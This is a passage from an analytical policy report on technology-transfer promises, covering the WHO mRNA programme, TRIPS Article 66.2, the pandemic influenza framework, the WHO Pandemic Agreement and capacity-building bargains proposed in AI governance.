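When Afrigen received its certificate, Charles Gore, who heads the Patent Pool, said there was "no point having the capacity if you then walk away". Partners will have to sell products to governments, and their vaccines will probably cost more than those of companies that have supplied large markets for years. The programme does not guarantee them any purchases, and WHO does not buy vaccines itself. Friede, of WHO, told Herder and Benavides that the programme would be a success overall if a handful of the manufacturers managed to make mRNA vaccines.

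### Who sets the terms

Herder and Benavides accept that the programme shares knowledge more openly than the drug industry normally does. Partners receive a royalty-free licence that the Patent Pool cannot revoke, and in return they let the Pool share their improvements with the other partners. Herder and Benavides mainly object that the programme is otherwise too much like the industry it was meant to improve on.

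They first criticise the terms on price. The terms cap a partner's price at production cost plus 20 per cent, but only for a product aimed at a disease that WHO has declared an international emergency. None of the diseases the partners were working on had that status at the time, so the terms did not limit their prices.

Gore replied that the Patent Pool traditionally leaves pricing to competition, in this case among the 15 companies receiving the technology. Officials also assumed that governments in poorer countries would not buy an expensive vaccine. Relying on competition is reasonable if many partners reach the market, but if only a handful succeed, as Friede expected, a country may find one regional producer or none. A strict price limit could ruin a new producer with high costs, though, so tighter terms might lower the official price of vaccines in poorer countries but leave fewer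 factories to make them.

The network's terms for deals with outside companies are also loose. A partner that obtains another company's technology only has to make "reasonable efforts" to get a licence for the rest of the network. Quantoom, a Belgian company that sells machines for making mRNA, counted seven of the 15 partners as customers. When it helps a partner design a vaccine, it gets a licence to whatever the partner invents in the project. Herder and Benavides worry that an outside company could collect much of the network's knowledge this way and then be bought by a larger one.

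Yet outsiders have also provided money and equipment that the programme could not. The Gates Foundation gave $40 million to Quantoom, Biovac and the Senegalese partner, and CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics, supported four of the manufacturers. Stricter rules might have put them off. Chan Park, the Patent Pool's head lawyer, stressed that licences to partners' inventions come back to the Patent Pool automatically. The other manufacturers would therefore keep their rights if a partner were sold, or if Afrigen were, which Kieny expected to happen eventually.

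The study is strongest on control. The Patent Pool set up its own five-person team to manage the transfers, so knowledge went from Afrigen to the Patent Pool before reaching the manufacturers. Amin Khan, who worked with Afrigen and had more than 30 years in the industry, said a transfer team has to be in the plant sending the technology. Officials from WHO and the Patent Pool also chaired the two committees that advised on spending, and neither committee included representatives of the partner countries' governments.

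Brazil's state-owned Bio-Manguinhos applied to be a regional centre that would develop the entire process and teach it to others in Latin America. WHO chose it, but when its staff visited Cape Town in April 2022, they found that it had become one of the recipients instead. It had not signed the transfer agreement by 2024, partly because of an existing contract with AstraZeneca. One of its managers also objected to giving private companies technology that Brazilian taxpayers had paid for and getting nothing in return.

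Park's defence was that the Patent Pool could insist on sharing only because it controlled the money. It can only ask drug companies for licences to existing medicines, but here it was paying for the technology and could set the terms. Without central control, the 15 manufacturers might well have kept their improvements to themselves. This argument justifies central control of the licences better than it justifies having administrators pass on practical knowledge. Sinergium later hosted a technical lead from Afrigen and said the visit had saved time and money, which supports Khan's point.

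Dutt, Mazzucato and Torreele (2024) were less critical in *An mRNA technology transfer programme and economic sustainability in health care*, which draws on a case study they carried out in 2022 and 2023. They found that the programme had adopted parts of their vision for sharing health technology but still had to do more to treat that technology as a common good.

An original manufacturer can hold newcomers back with patents as well as by refusing to teach. Herder and Benavides counted 159 mRNA-related patent filings since 2006 in the partner countries with data, 56 of them from 2020 to 2022. The programme's licence does not protect a partner from someone else's patent. The Patent Pool provides information about patents but does not guarantee that a partner is free to sell its vaccine. South African researchers are developing new lipids partly to avoid depending on other companies' inventions.

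### BioNTech's plant in Kigali

BioNTech, one of the companies that would not help the programme, offered Africa a factory instead. It builds production units, called BioNTainers, out of shipping containers and equips them before shipping them to the site. It broke ground in Kigali, Rwanda's capital, in June 2022 and opened the site in December 2023. The company planned to own and run the plant at first and to pass know-how to local partners later.

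This approach solves the problem that occupied Afrigen for years, because the process comes with the people who designed it. It has also attracted more money than the WHO programme. BioNTech invested about $150 million, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. CEPI then committed up to $145 million, according to Fierce Pharma's *BioNTech, flush with $145M from CEPI, looks to expand mRNA vaccine production*. In October 2025 the European Commission pledged a €35 million grant and the European Investment Bank offered a loan of up to €60 million, according to Fierce Pharma's *BioNTech's African mRNA vaccine production push gets EU funding boost*. The public offers for this plant come to about $250 million, more than twice what donors had committed to the WHO programme by 2024.

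BioNTech's Kigali plant was originally meant to make Covid vaccines for Africa, but it has still not become the large vaccine factory the continent was promised. According to Pharmaceutical Technology, it makes vaccines for BioNTech's malaria and tuberculosis development programmes while the company continues to expand the site. When the plant opened, BioNTech planned to make test batches in 2025, according to World Pharmaceuticals. As of late 2026, there were no public reports that the plant was routinely producing an approved vaccine. For now, Kigali and Cape Town both make mRNA mainly for research and trials.

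In September 2026, BioNTech announced that it would close plants in Marburg, Tübingen and Idar-Oberstein in Germany and another in Singapore after failing to find buyers, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *BioNTech, Almanya ve Singapur'daki üretim tesislerini kapatıyor*. About 1,800 people stand to lose their jobs. The Kigali plant was not on the list, and its public funding may help protect it. But the closures are a warning for both approaches, because experienced staff and the original technology were not enough to attract buyers for these plants.

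Biovac, the first manufacturer to complete the mRNA transfer, seems to have drawn a similar conclusion and is relying on other products to keep its factory busy. The European Investment Bank is lending it €75 million to expand by the end of 2028, ABC News' *South Africa's Biovac aims to dramatically increase vaccine production* (2026) reported. None of the vaccines planned for its new plant, starting with cholera, uses mRNA.

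The two approaches would leave a host with different things if they failed. If BioNTech left Kigali before handing over its process, Rwanda would have trained workers but would probably need the company's permission to keep using what they had learned. If Afrigen closed, its partners would still have the documents, the tests and an irrevocable licence, though some might not have a working production line.

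## Can a technology transfer promise be enforced?

The makers of Covid vaccines could refuse to share their technology with WHO's mRNA programme because they had not promised to. Governments have tried to prevent such refusals by writing technology transfer into treaties. Usually, developing countries open a market, protect foreign patents or share virus samples, and rich countries or their companies promise technology in return. The technology usually comes last in the exchange, so the fourth dispute about capacity-building pledges is whether a promise made to secure a deal binds anyone afterwards.

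Optimists think that even a loosely worded promise gives a poor country something to invoke, and that governments can tighten the wording over time. Sceptics expect the promise to lapse once the other side has what it wanted. The best-known example has been in force since 1995, long enough to test both views.

### The bargain over patents

The TRIPS Agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, requires members to meet common minimum standards for protecting patents, trade secrets and copyright. Companies in rich countries own most of the patents, and developing countries saw technology transfer as part of what they would get in return for protecting them.

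Under Article 66.2, developed members "shall provide incentives to enterprises and institutions in their territories" to encourage technology transfer to the least developed countries, a United Nations category for the poorest states. The aim is to help these countries create "a sound and viable technological base". The word "shall" makes this a legal duty, and WTO ministers confirmed in 2001 that it was mandatory.

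The treaty places the duty on governments, which only have to offer incentives. If a government offers a tax break for training engineers in Malawi and no company applies, the government has arguably complied. Lawyers can argue that the incentives also have to work, but the treaty sets no amount or deadline. It does not define technology transfer or list the developed countries.

For its first three years, the promise was not on the agenda of the TRIPS Council, the committee that oversees the treaty, according to the WTO staff paper *Least-developed countries, transfer of technology and the TRIPS Agreement* (Watal and Caminero, 2018). In 1998 Haiti asked what rich members were doing to keep it, and a few reports began to arrive. In February 2003 the Council required developed members to report in full every three years and send updates in between. The reports must describe each incentive,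 the agency that offers it and the organisations that can use it, and include any information members have about which technology was transferred, on what terms and to which countries.

Rich countries had much less trouble enforcing the patent obligations that developing countries accepted in the same bargain. In 1996 the United States complained that India lacked a proper system for receiving patent applications on medicines and farm chemicals. By the end of 1997 it had won both the original case and the appeal that India brought, and India changed its law in 1999.

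The least developed countries have not yet had to apply most of the treaty, because other members have repeatedly extended their grace period, which now runs to 2034. India and other developing countries outside this group had to comply much sooner, and the technology transfer promise in Article 66.2 did not cover them.

### What rich countries reported

*Does TRIPS Art. 66.2 Encourage Technology Transfer to LDCs?* (Moon, 2008) reviewed all 56 reports (830 pages) that developed countries submitted to the TRIPS Council from 1999 to 2007. It tested whether the promise had led governments to do more than they would have done anyway. It did not try to measure how much technology had reached the poorest countries.

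Moon listed each programme once and recorded which countries it was for, whether it was technical, and whether it passed on skills, knowledge or technology. The definition was so broad that scholarships in technical subjects, insurance for technology companies investing in poor countries and even support for primary schools could qualify.

| Programmes reported, 1999–2007 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
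| All | 292 | 100% |
| Aimed specifically at least developed WTO members | 90 | 31% |
| Aimed at them and involving technology transfer | 64 | 22% |

Many of the others had little to do with the promise. Spain reported a database of Spanish-language patents for Latin America, though no Spanish-speaking country there is in the poorest group. Australia listed about $300 million of aid for better government without saying how much of it, if any, involved technology. Germany said its investment programme did not disadvantage the poorest countries, "but neither are there any special advantages". Ireland said it was not involved in technology transfer at all.

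The 22 per cent could be too high or too low. Governments were describing their own work, so they had reason to include anything that might count, and a stricter definition would have lowered the share. But Moon left out programmes open to a whole region or to all developing countries, which may have given the poorest countries some benefit.

Only Sweden linked a particular programme to Article 66.2. The only evidence came from reports by the governments that owed the incentives. These reports gave funding figures for half of the programmes, and those figures often covered a whole aid budget. Moon therefore could not tell whether the promise had produced any incentives beyond ordinary foreign aid.

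Reporting was also patchy. Of the OECD's 30 members, 21 had reported at least once, and none had reported every year. Moon assumed that countries that never reported had no policy. That is a little harsh, since a government can run a programme without telling the WTO, but reporting is the easiest part of the promise to keep.

Governments have since reported many more programmes. In *Reflection on the implementation of Decision on Implementation of Article 66.2*, another WTO staff paper, Van Weelde, Wu and colleagues (2023) reviewed 708 from 2018 to 2020 alone. They sorted these into seven fields and asked the least developed countries which mattered most to them. The countries chose agriculture and food, the environment, information technology, and health over intellectual property, business and finance, and education and social sciences.

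The rise from 292 programmes to 708 may reflect more complete reporting by governments, so it does not show that more technology was transferred. Watal and Caminero found that, more than twenty years after the treaty took effect, members still disagreed about what "transfer of technology" and "incentives" meant. They concluded that both sides needed to improve the system before anyone could assess its effects in the poorest countries.

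When Moon wrote, no least developed country had brought a WTO complaint about Article 66.2. Moon thought a complaint unlikely because the wording was too vague for anyone to predict the result. Winning might not help much either, because the WTO's usual remedy is to let the winner restrict trade with the loser. A very poor country that raised tariffs on American or European goods would mostly hurt its own consumers.

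### The defence that companies own the technology

Rich governments can fairly reply that they do not own most of the technology. A ministry cannot order a drug company to send its engineers to Dhaka, and few voters would want it to have that power. On this view, governments only ever promised to encourage companies to transfer technology, and the poorest countries should judge the promise by the effort governments make.

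Article 66.2 requires governments only to provide incentives, which they fully control, so ownership of the technology does not explain why two-thirds of the programmes were not aimed specifically at the poorest members.

A general grant programme can be generous and still bring no technology to the countries named in the treaty. Suppose a company would earn $2 million by sharing a process with a factory in a middle-income country and $1 million by sharing it with one in a least developed country. A $500,000 grant for work in any developing country leaves the first option $1 million ahead, so the company chooses it. To change that decision, the government would have to offer over $1 million more for work in the least developed country.

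Governments also own some technology, or pay for the research behind it. US government scientists trained Afrigen's staff when Moderna would not. The Pandemic Agreement, a treaty that WHO's members adopted in 2025, requires each government that joins to develop a policy on putting access conditions into its research contracts. These conditions may include licences for manufacturers in developing countries. The policy would apply before a company has a finished product, while it still wants the government's funding.

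### Flu viruses in return for vaccine doses

A country where a new flu strain appears has virus samples that vaccine makers need. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to WHO's laboratories, because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO's members settled the dispute in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Under it, countries share viruses with pandemic potential, and companies that receive them from WHO's network sign a contract with WHO.

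The contracts are legally binding and vary with the kind of recipient, according to WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts*. Makers of vaccines and antiviral drugs have the most demanding obligations, while universities and makers of products such as test kits have lighter ones. Under WHO's standard contract, *SMTA 2*, vaccine and drug makers choose at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10 per cent of their pandemic vaccine to WHO as they produce it, selling WHO a share at affordable prices, or licensing their technology to manufacturers in developing countries. WHO sets the timetable after consulting the framework's advisory group.

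WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* counts more than 100 signed contracts, including 15 with makers of vaccines and antivirals. Together they secure about 11 per cent of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antivirals and 250,000 test kits. Manufacturers have separately paid $350 million towards preparedness. If the 11 per cent applied to all the pandemic vaccine that Taaffe and colleagues estimate the world could make in a year, WHO would receive about 450 million to 900 million doses, while low-income and lower-middle-income countries have more than 3.6 billion people.

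Companies have not yet had to hand over the doses, because there has been no flu pandemic since they signed. During Covid some governments stopped vaccine exports, and a contract with WHO might not get doses out of a country that does this. Even so, anyone can check whether a company has signed and, in a pandemic, how much it has delivered.

WHO's summary of results mentions no licences. The sceptics would expect companies, given the choice, to give away doses rather than teach a possible competitor. The framework's clearest promises therefore build hardly any ability to make vaccines.

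The money has done more for skills, though mainly in laboratories and regulation. WHO reports supporting 86 countries. The head of Egypt's drug regulator credits this support with helping the agency reach the third of WHO's four levels of regulatory maturity, making it the first in Africa to do so for both vaccines and medicines. The agency's rating was assessed externally, but the credit given to WHO's support comes from a recipient and appears on WHO's own website.

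### The Pandemic Agreement

In May 2020 WHO opened a pool where companies could share Covid technology voluntarily, and the vaccine makers ignored it. When negotiations on a pandemic treaty began in 2022, developing countries wanted firmer commitments. Medicines Law & Policy's *Transfer of technology and know-how for the production of pandemic-related health products* (2025), by the lawyer Ellen 't Hoen, describes how the talks nearly collapsed in April 2025 over the word "voluntary", which the European Union, pressed by Germany, wanted in the treaty's definition of technology transfer. Developing countries refused, partly to avoid weakening governments' right under WTO law to override patents in some circumstances.

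The compromise omits "voluntary" and describes technology transfer "as mutually agreed". A footnote defines this as "willingly undertaken and on mutually agreed terms", and leaves rights under other treaties unaffected. Governments therefore kept their existing powers but gained no new power to obtain know-how from an unwilling company abroad. Negotiators also dropped a proposal to compel companies to share trade secrets across borders.

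The WHO Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025, has an article on technology transfer (WHO, 2025). Governments must promote technology transfer, make licences available for technology they own, and encourage companies to do the same, but nearly every duty is qualified by a phrase such as "as appropriate". 't Hoen concluded that the article creates few new binding obligations, and saw its main benefit as a permanent forum where governments will have to discuss technology transfer.

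Another article, on sharing pathogens, is much more exact because it builds on the flu framework. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would have to give WHO access to a target of 20 per cent of its vaccines, drugs and tests as it makes them. The manufacturer would donate at least half of that, and WHO could buy the rest at affordable prices. The contracts would also include options for training, licences to manufacturers in developing countries and technology transfer "as mutually agreed", but again with no set amounts.

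The treaty's enforcement is mild. Governments report on their actions, and WHO publishes the reports. A committee reviews them and can make recommendations, but its work must be "non-adversarial" and "non-punitive". Disputes between two governments go to arbitration only if both agree. The contracts could be easier to enforce, since WHO could bring a claim against a company that broke one.

None of this is in force. Governments cannot sign the treaty until they agree an annex on how pathogen sharing will work, and 60 must then ratify it. In May 2026 they extended the deadline for the annex by a year, to May 2027. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that nine rounds of talks had produced no agreement by mid-November, although a Brazilian ambassador said there had been substantial progress. Three more rounds are due between January and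 March 2027.

The remaining dispute is largely about enforceability. Developing countries want a standard contract attached to the annex, as in the flu framework, so that everyone knows the terms before a pandemic. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes Indonesia's reply to the complaint that this approach is too transactional: "There is nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to."

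*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that the proposals from the European Union and the African countries both include legally binding contracts. But the EU and other rich countries object to imposing full obligations on every user from the earliest stage of research, because they fear this would slow the work, burden small companies and push others to get their samples elsewhere.

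That last risk is serious, because the bargain works only if companies need WHO's samples. Once someone publishes the genetic sequence of a virus, a company can design an mRNA vaccine without having the virus. *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026), a briefing for the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, argues that control over samples therefore gives little reliable leverage. It proposes imposing the duties when a company asks governments to approve or buy its product. That would be easier to enforce, but governments with the largest markets would have the most leverage, and poorer countries would have to rely on them to use it.

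### What host governments may not demand

Trade law is stricter about what host countries can demand than about what suppliers' governments must provide. The WTO's agreement on investment measures bans local-parts requirements. Under it, Japan, the European Communities and the United States won a case in 1998 against Indonesia, which had given tax and customs breaks to carmakers that used enough local parts. In 2016 the United States won a case against India, which had required some solar power projects to use Indian-made cells.

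The same agreement does not forbid a government from asking for training, a joint venture or technology. A government can also ask for these when it buys for its own use. Brazil, like most developing countries, has not joined the WTO's separate agreement on government purchasing, which bans such conditions, so it can attach them to its vaccine purchases. India could not use this exception for solar power because its government was buying electricity but placed the condition on the solar cells used to generate it.

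China accepted stricter terms when it joined the WTO in 2001. It promised not to make approval of an investment depend on technology transfer, local content or research in China, and not to enforce contract clauses that required them. The European Union complained to the WTO in 2018 that China was still pressing companies to hand over technology, and the United States brought a related case about licensing rules. China changed some of the rules in 2019, but it was also facing American tariffs, so the change cannot be credited to the WTO cases alone. Unwritten pressure is harder to prove than a written rule. A supplier would have to show that an official hinted at a condition, much as a poor country would have to show that an incentive was never real.

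Many investment treaties go further and let a company sue the host directly. Mobil and Murphy Oil did this when a Canadian regulator required offshore oil producers to spend money on research and training in Newfoundland. In 2012 a tribunal ruled by majority that the requirement broke the North American Free Trade Agreement, and it later awarded the companies about 17 million Canadian dollars. Nigeria asks much the same of its oil companies, which is lawful unless it has signed a treaty that forbids it. A host therefore needs to check its treaties before drafting its demands.

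Algeria could ban imported phones partly because it is outside the WTO. WTO members can restrict imports when they run short of foreign currency, but they must justify the restrictions to other members. Algeria does have a trade agreement with the European Union, and in 2024 the EU opened a dispute under it over later Algerian restrictions on trade and investment.

### Five features of a promise that outsiders can check

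The flu contracts are easier to check than Article 66.2, mostly because they specify who owes how much and by when, require a report that the recipient can contest, and include a sanction.

| | Article 66.2 | Flu contracts | Pandemic Agreement on technology transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named party | "Developed" members, with no list | Each company that signs | Each government that joins |
| Quantity | None | For example, at least 10% of production | None |
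| Date | None | As doses are made, on WHO's timetable | None |
| Report the recipient can contest | Governments report, and poor members can question them | WHO can check deliveries, but the countries awaiting doses are not parties | Public reports, with non-binding recommendations |
| Sanction | Trade retaliation, never used | A claim for breach of contract, never tested | None beyond publicity |

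Adding the missing features to a weak promise would help, and some would be easy to add. The UN climate convention lists the countries that must support technology transfer and requires them to help finance it. *Meaningful Technology Transfer to the LDCs* (Moon, 2011) proposed a proper monitoring mechanism for Article 66.2. The earlier study had already suggested asking each government how its incentives differed from what it would have done anyway, and having the poorest countries submit their own reports. Recipients know best whether anyone learned anything, but their ministries may not have enough staff to write another report.

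A promise can have all five features and still achieve little if it measures the wrong thing, as India's rule on research spending did. Negotiators who want a clear number will tend to choose doses, because skills are harder to count. They can avoid this by naming a test that someone else already runs, such as a regulator's approval of a vaccine made by the host's own staff.

The sanction is the hardest feature to obtain, because a host that has already kept its side of the deal has to rely on a court or on goodwill. Brazil could suspend its medicine partnerships because it was still buying the products. Moon asked why the poorest countries should apply the parts of TRIPS that may harm them if the technology never comes. Those countries can lawfully withhold most of the intellectual property protection TRIPS requires until their grace period ends, but India would have faced another case if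 it had tried the same.

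## Why AI governance proposals include capacity-building

Proposals for governing AI often include a bargain like the ones behind TRIPS and the flu framework. Developing countries would accept common rules in return for technology, training or money from the countries and companies that lead in AI. No AI treaty yet contains such an exchange. Supporters cite the dangers of AI and earlier agreements on nuclear power, while critics cite past deals that disappointed poorer countries.

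### What developing countries would give and get

The rules mostly concern frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. A few companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China. A developing country that joined would adopt safety standards for such systems on its territory and share information so that other countries could check its compliance. It would also agree not to help others evade the rules. For example, it might have to stop traders from reselling advanced chips to a country that cannot buy them directly, or refuse to host a data centre for a company escaping stricter rules at home.

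A country that joins an AI governance agreement might receive grants, training courses, cheaper access to models, or compute (the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models) in return. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, includes both sides of this exchange. One annex would create a common framework for testing frontier AI. Another would offer shared compute, data in many languages and a voluntary trust fund.

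Some capacity-building would also help a country meet its obligations under an agreement. A regulator that cannot test a model cannot tell whether the model meets a standard, and a ministry without AI specialists will struggle to negotiate that standard. Suppliers have little reason to withhold this training, because it makes the rules work better and creates no competitors. They have more reason to withhold training that would teach the host country's engineers to build models.

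### Reasons to share and things to share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines AI benefit-sharing as efforts to widen and speed up other countries' access to the economic and social gains from AI. The report, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, gives three motives for benefit-sharing.

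AI governance proposals include capacity-building for three reasons. The first is economic growth in poorer countries. Many people there lack the computers and internet connections that AI requires, and automation could undercut industries that compete on low wages. The second is technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs. The third is geopolitical. A leading AI state may share benefits to win support for safety rules, get help enforcing export controls, or gain customers for its companies.

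The motives lead to different offers. A donor interested in growth might pay for rural internet and AI tools for clinics, while one interested in the recipient's self-determination might pay for local researchers and compute. A government seeking allies might offer its own companies' models on favourable terms and expect diplomatic support in return.

Dennis and colleagues also sort benefit-sharing by what the recipient gets. The table adds what each kind could do for the host's own abilities.

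| What is shared | Examples | Likely effect on the host's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for building AI | Compute, data, training methods, skilled people | Can lead to adapting models and eventually designing them |
| Access to advanced AI | Apps, paid connections to a company's models, models to download | Teaches people to use AI, and to adapt it if they can download the model |
| Money | Cash transfers, shares in AI companies, a global development fund | Depends on how the host spends it |

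Capacity-building is only one part of benefit-sharing. A country could receive a large payment or free use of an excellent model and still be unable to change the technology.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group, puts more weight on safety. Its *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit-sharing as a fair distribution of AI's gains "under conditions of safety". The framework has three pillars: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and building capacity, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Adan and colleagues therefore include preventing that spread in benefit-sharing itself, whereas Dennis and colleagues treat the spread as a risk to manage.

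### The argument for linking help to rules

The case for offering capacity-building in return for support on AI governance has five premises:

1. Governing AI safely requires many countries to take part, including those that do not build frontier models.
2. Developing countries will take part if they gain from it.
3. They value help in building their own AI capability.
4. Those who offer the help can promise it credibly.
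5. They can deliver it without spreading dangerous capabilities.

Dennis and colleagues argue that harm from AI can cross borders, because a model that helps someone make a biological weapon is dangerous wherever it runs. Every country is safer if all of them keep to a standard, but each may be tempted to let the others bear the cost. UN officials add that people everywhere will live with the results. Secretary-General António Guterres said in July 2026 that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

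However, an agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier AI, far more than one signed by a hundred other countries without them. When the United States restricted chip exports to China, it needed help from the governments of Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, all of them rich. Experts at a July 2026 meeting doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

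The objection is strong today, but it weakens as AI spreads. Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters. Banned buyers can also get chips through a third country. These are good reasons to include developing countries that trade chips or host large data centres, but much weaker reasons to think every country must sign before the rules can work.

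### The nuclear comparison

Supporters of the second premise often cite nuclear power. Under the Atoms for Peace programme, which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953, the United States gave other countries research reactors and training in return for promises not to use them for weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970 and joined by almost every country, contains a similar exchange. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections, and they kept a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Dennis and colleagues describe a comparable American proposal for AI, which they credit to Cullen O'Keefe. Under that proposal, members would develop AI safely and keep high-risk models from non-members.

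The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's wide membership does not show that the offer of civilian nuclear technology persuaded countries to join. Many had no plans for a bomb, and some mainly wanted their neighbours to give up their plans. AI is also easier to obtain than reactors were. A country that wanted a reactor in the 1950s had few sellers to choose from, but a country today can download a capable Chinese AI model for free.

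Suppose that each year the rules cost a country $20 million in inspections and lost business, and the package it receives for accepting them is worth $50 million. If the country could get $40 million of that value elsewhere without conditions, the package adds only $10 million, and joining leaves the country $10 million worse off than if it had stayed out. The offer therefore has to include something the country cannot easily get otherwise, such as large amounts of compute or years of close technical help, which are also the most expensive things to give.

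### What governments ask for

Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, the organisers asked governments and other groups about their priorities. According to Brookings, governments ranked capacity-building first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first. In their account of the meeting, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* summarises, the co-chairs stressed building "capacity, not access alone". The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress to back up what governments had already promised, in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026).

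A government can rank its priorities without giving anything up, however, so a ranking does not show what it would sacrifice for its first choice. Algeria wanted phone manufacturing and got kit assembly, and African governments that wanted skills from Huawei also wanted cheap networks. A finance minister may prefer inexpensive AI for the tax office to a ten-year research programme. Developing countries also want influence, and in September they called for a greater role in shaping the rules, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters story. Countries may be more willing to follow a safety standard they helped write than one they were paid to accept.

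The difference between the rankings could still make a bargain possible, because each side cares most about something the other can provide. It could also lead to talks in which neither side discusses what the other came for. The first official US–China dialogue on AI, in 2024, produced little. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted export controls lifted.

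### Can the help be promised, and is it safe to give?

For Dennis and colleagues, negotiators would have to make the fourth premise true through "commitment and accountability mechanisms". They warn that a leading AI state could withdraw the benefits once a recipient relied on them, leaving the recipient more vulnerable than before. Most of the help would also arrive after the recipient had changed its laws, as in the TRIPS bargain.

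Access to another country's AI models can end quickly. In June 2026 the United States imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which seriously disrupted the companies and governments using them abroad (Capelouto, *Token diplomacy*, 2026). The models became available again on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). The government acted for security reasons, not to punish its partners. This makes the episode more troubling for anyone hoping to rely on a promise of access, because a supplier can sincerely intend to share its best models and still stop when it decides they are too dangerous.

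Supporters of the fifth premise, including Adan and colleagues, think that careful design can separate useful help from dangerous help. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk measures, such as basic digital infrastructure and AI applications for development goals. But many AI skills serve several purposes. An engineer who learns to adapt an open-weight model to a local language can use much the same method to remove the model's safeguards. Nuclear assistance carried a similar risk. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. A trained engineer's later work is harder to monitor than plutonium, which inspectors can weigh.

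Sharing can also encourage a country to race for the frontier. Suppose a country could spend $15 billion on a frontier AI project that would be worth $100 billion if it succeeded. With a 10 per cent chance of success, the project loses $5 billion on average, so the country stays out. If shared technology raises the chance to 25 per cent, the average result becomes a gain of $10 billion:

0.25 × 100 − 15 = 10.

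In an invented example, a country gives up its AI project because it is offered $12 billion to stay out of the race. The mechanism matches what Dennis and colleagues report from models of AI competition, in which some kinds of sharing ease a race and others intensify it. It matters most for richer countries just behind the leaders, because few developing countries are close enough to the frontier for it to apply.

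The Carnegie Endowment opposes "chips for safety", a deal in which the United States would relax its export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. This is partly because China already builds frontier models, so the chips could add directly to the capabilities that worry American officials. Giving a few hundred chips to a university in Malawi would not raise that concern.

The fourth and fifth premises conflict. Suppliers can share AI most safely through paid access to a model on their own computers, because they can watch for misuse and cut off a user. But the host can rely on this arrangement least and learns the least from it. A downloaded model has the opposite strengths and weaknesses, because nobody can take it back from a government or a criminal. Negotiators can reduce the conflict, for instance by offering older open-weight models along with local compute, but they will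 probably not be able to promise permanent access to the most capable systems.

### Rival views of what sharing is for

Strategic sharing has a practical advantage because powerful states already want to pay for it. It can win them votes for a safety agreement, cooperation on export controls or a larger market for their companies. It also gives the supplier a reason to keep the recipient as a customer. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use it to press weaker ones into policies against the weaker states' interests. They add that some conditions, such as a ban on developing competing models or a requirement to use only the supplier's cloud computing, would directly undermine local capability.

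Supporters of self-determination start with what the recipient wants to be able to do. At the Geneva Dialogue, two civil-society coalitions called for a "Global South-led AI paradigm", according to APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends "compute coalitions", in which countries share computing resources and expertise, and cites a Brazilian plan to support 100 joint AI research projects with Latin American and African partners. Such coalitions are slower than buying from an American or Chinese company and will not soon produce frontier models, but they would give engineers more practice and leave fewer decisions to either superpower.

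Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, worry that sharing will deepen dependence on the United States or China. Both also worked on the Oxford framework, so they do not oppose sharing itself. They argue that it is becoming another way to compete for influence, like foreign aid, and that earlier benefit-sharing rarely changed who held power. For example, developing countries that gave researchers access to genetic resources seldom received the resulting medical products. They suggest looking for countries with the market power to demand better terms, such as India, OpenAI's second-largest market.

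American officials make the same complaint about China. A State Department spokesperson told Capelouto that Chinese promises of partnership "give way to dependency on Chinese infrastructure". The charge is partly fair, because a government that builds on Chinese models will need new versions and may inherit the models' treatment of political subjects. But a government that has downloaded a model can keep running and changing it whatever the Chinese government does, so it is less dependent than one that relies on an American company's servers. Either way, the government will probably need foreign chips.

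A fourth view is that cheap access makes local capability unnecessary. Dennis and colleagues note that software spreads more easily than physical technology and that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were available in most countries by January 2025. If prices keep falling, markets may deliver most of the gains without capacity-building pledges. Wang Jian, who designed the cloud business of the Chinese company Alibaba, compares AI to a resource such as energy, which is similar to the argument for buying Huawei's cheap networks.

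Brookings reports, though, that 2.2 billion people are still offline and cannot use even a free model. Countries also need some skill to judge foreign AI and to adapt it to their own languages and institutions. Tanzania is developing a national model that local start-ups can build using either Chinese or American models, and Cameroon is testing a small model for its civil servants, trained on government data. On the four-level scale of capability, both are adapting technology. Cheap access weakens the case for helping poor countries build frontier models from scratch, but it strengthens the case for teaching them to adapt models, since the models they would start from are now free.

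### The talks at the UN and in Delhi

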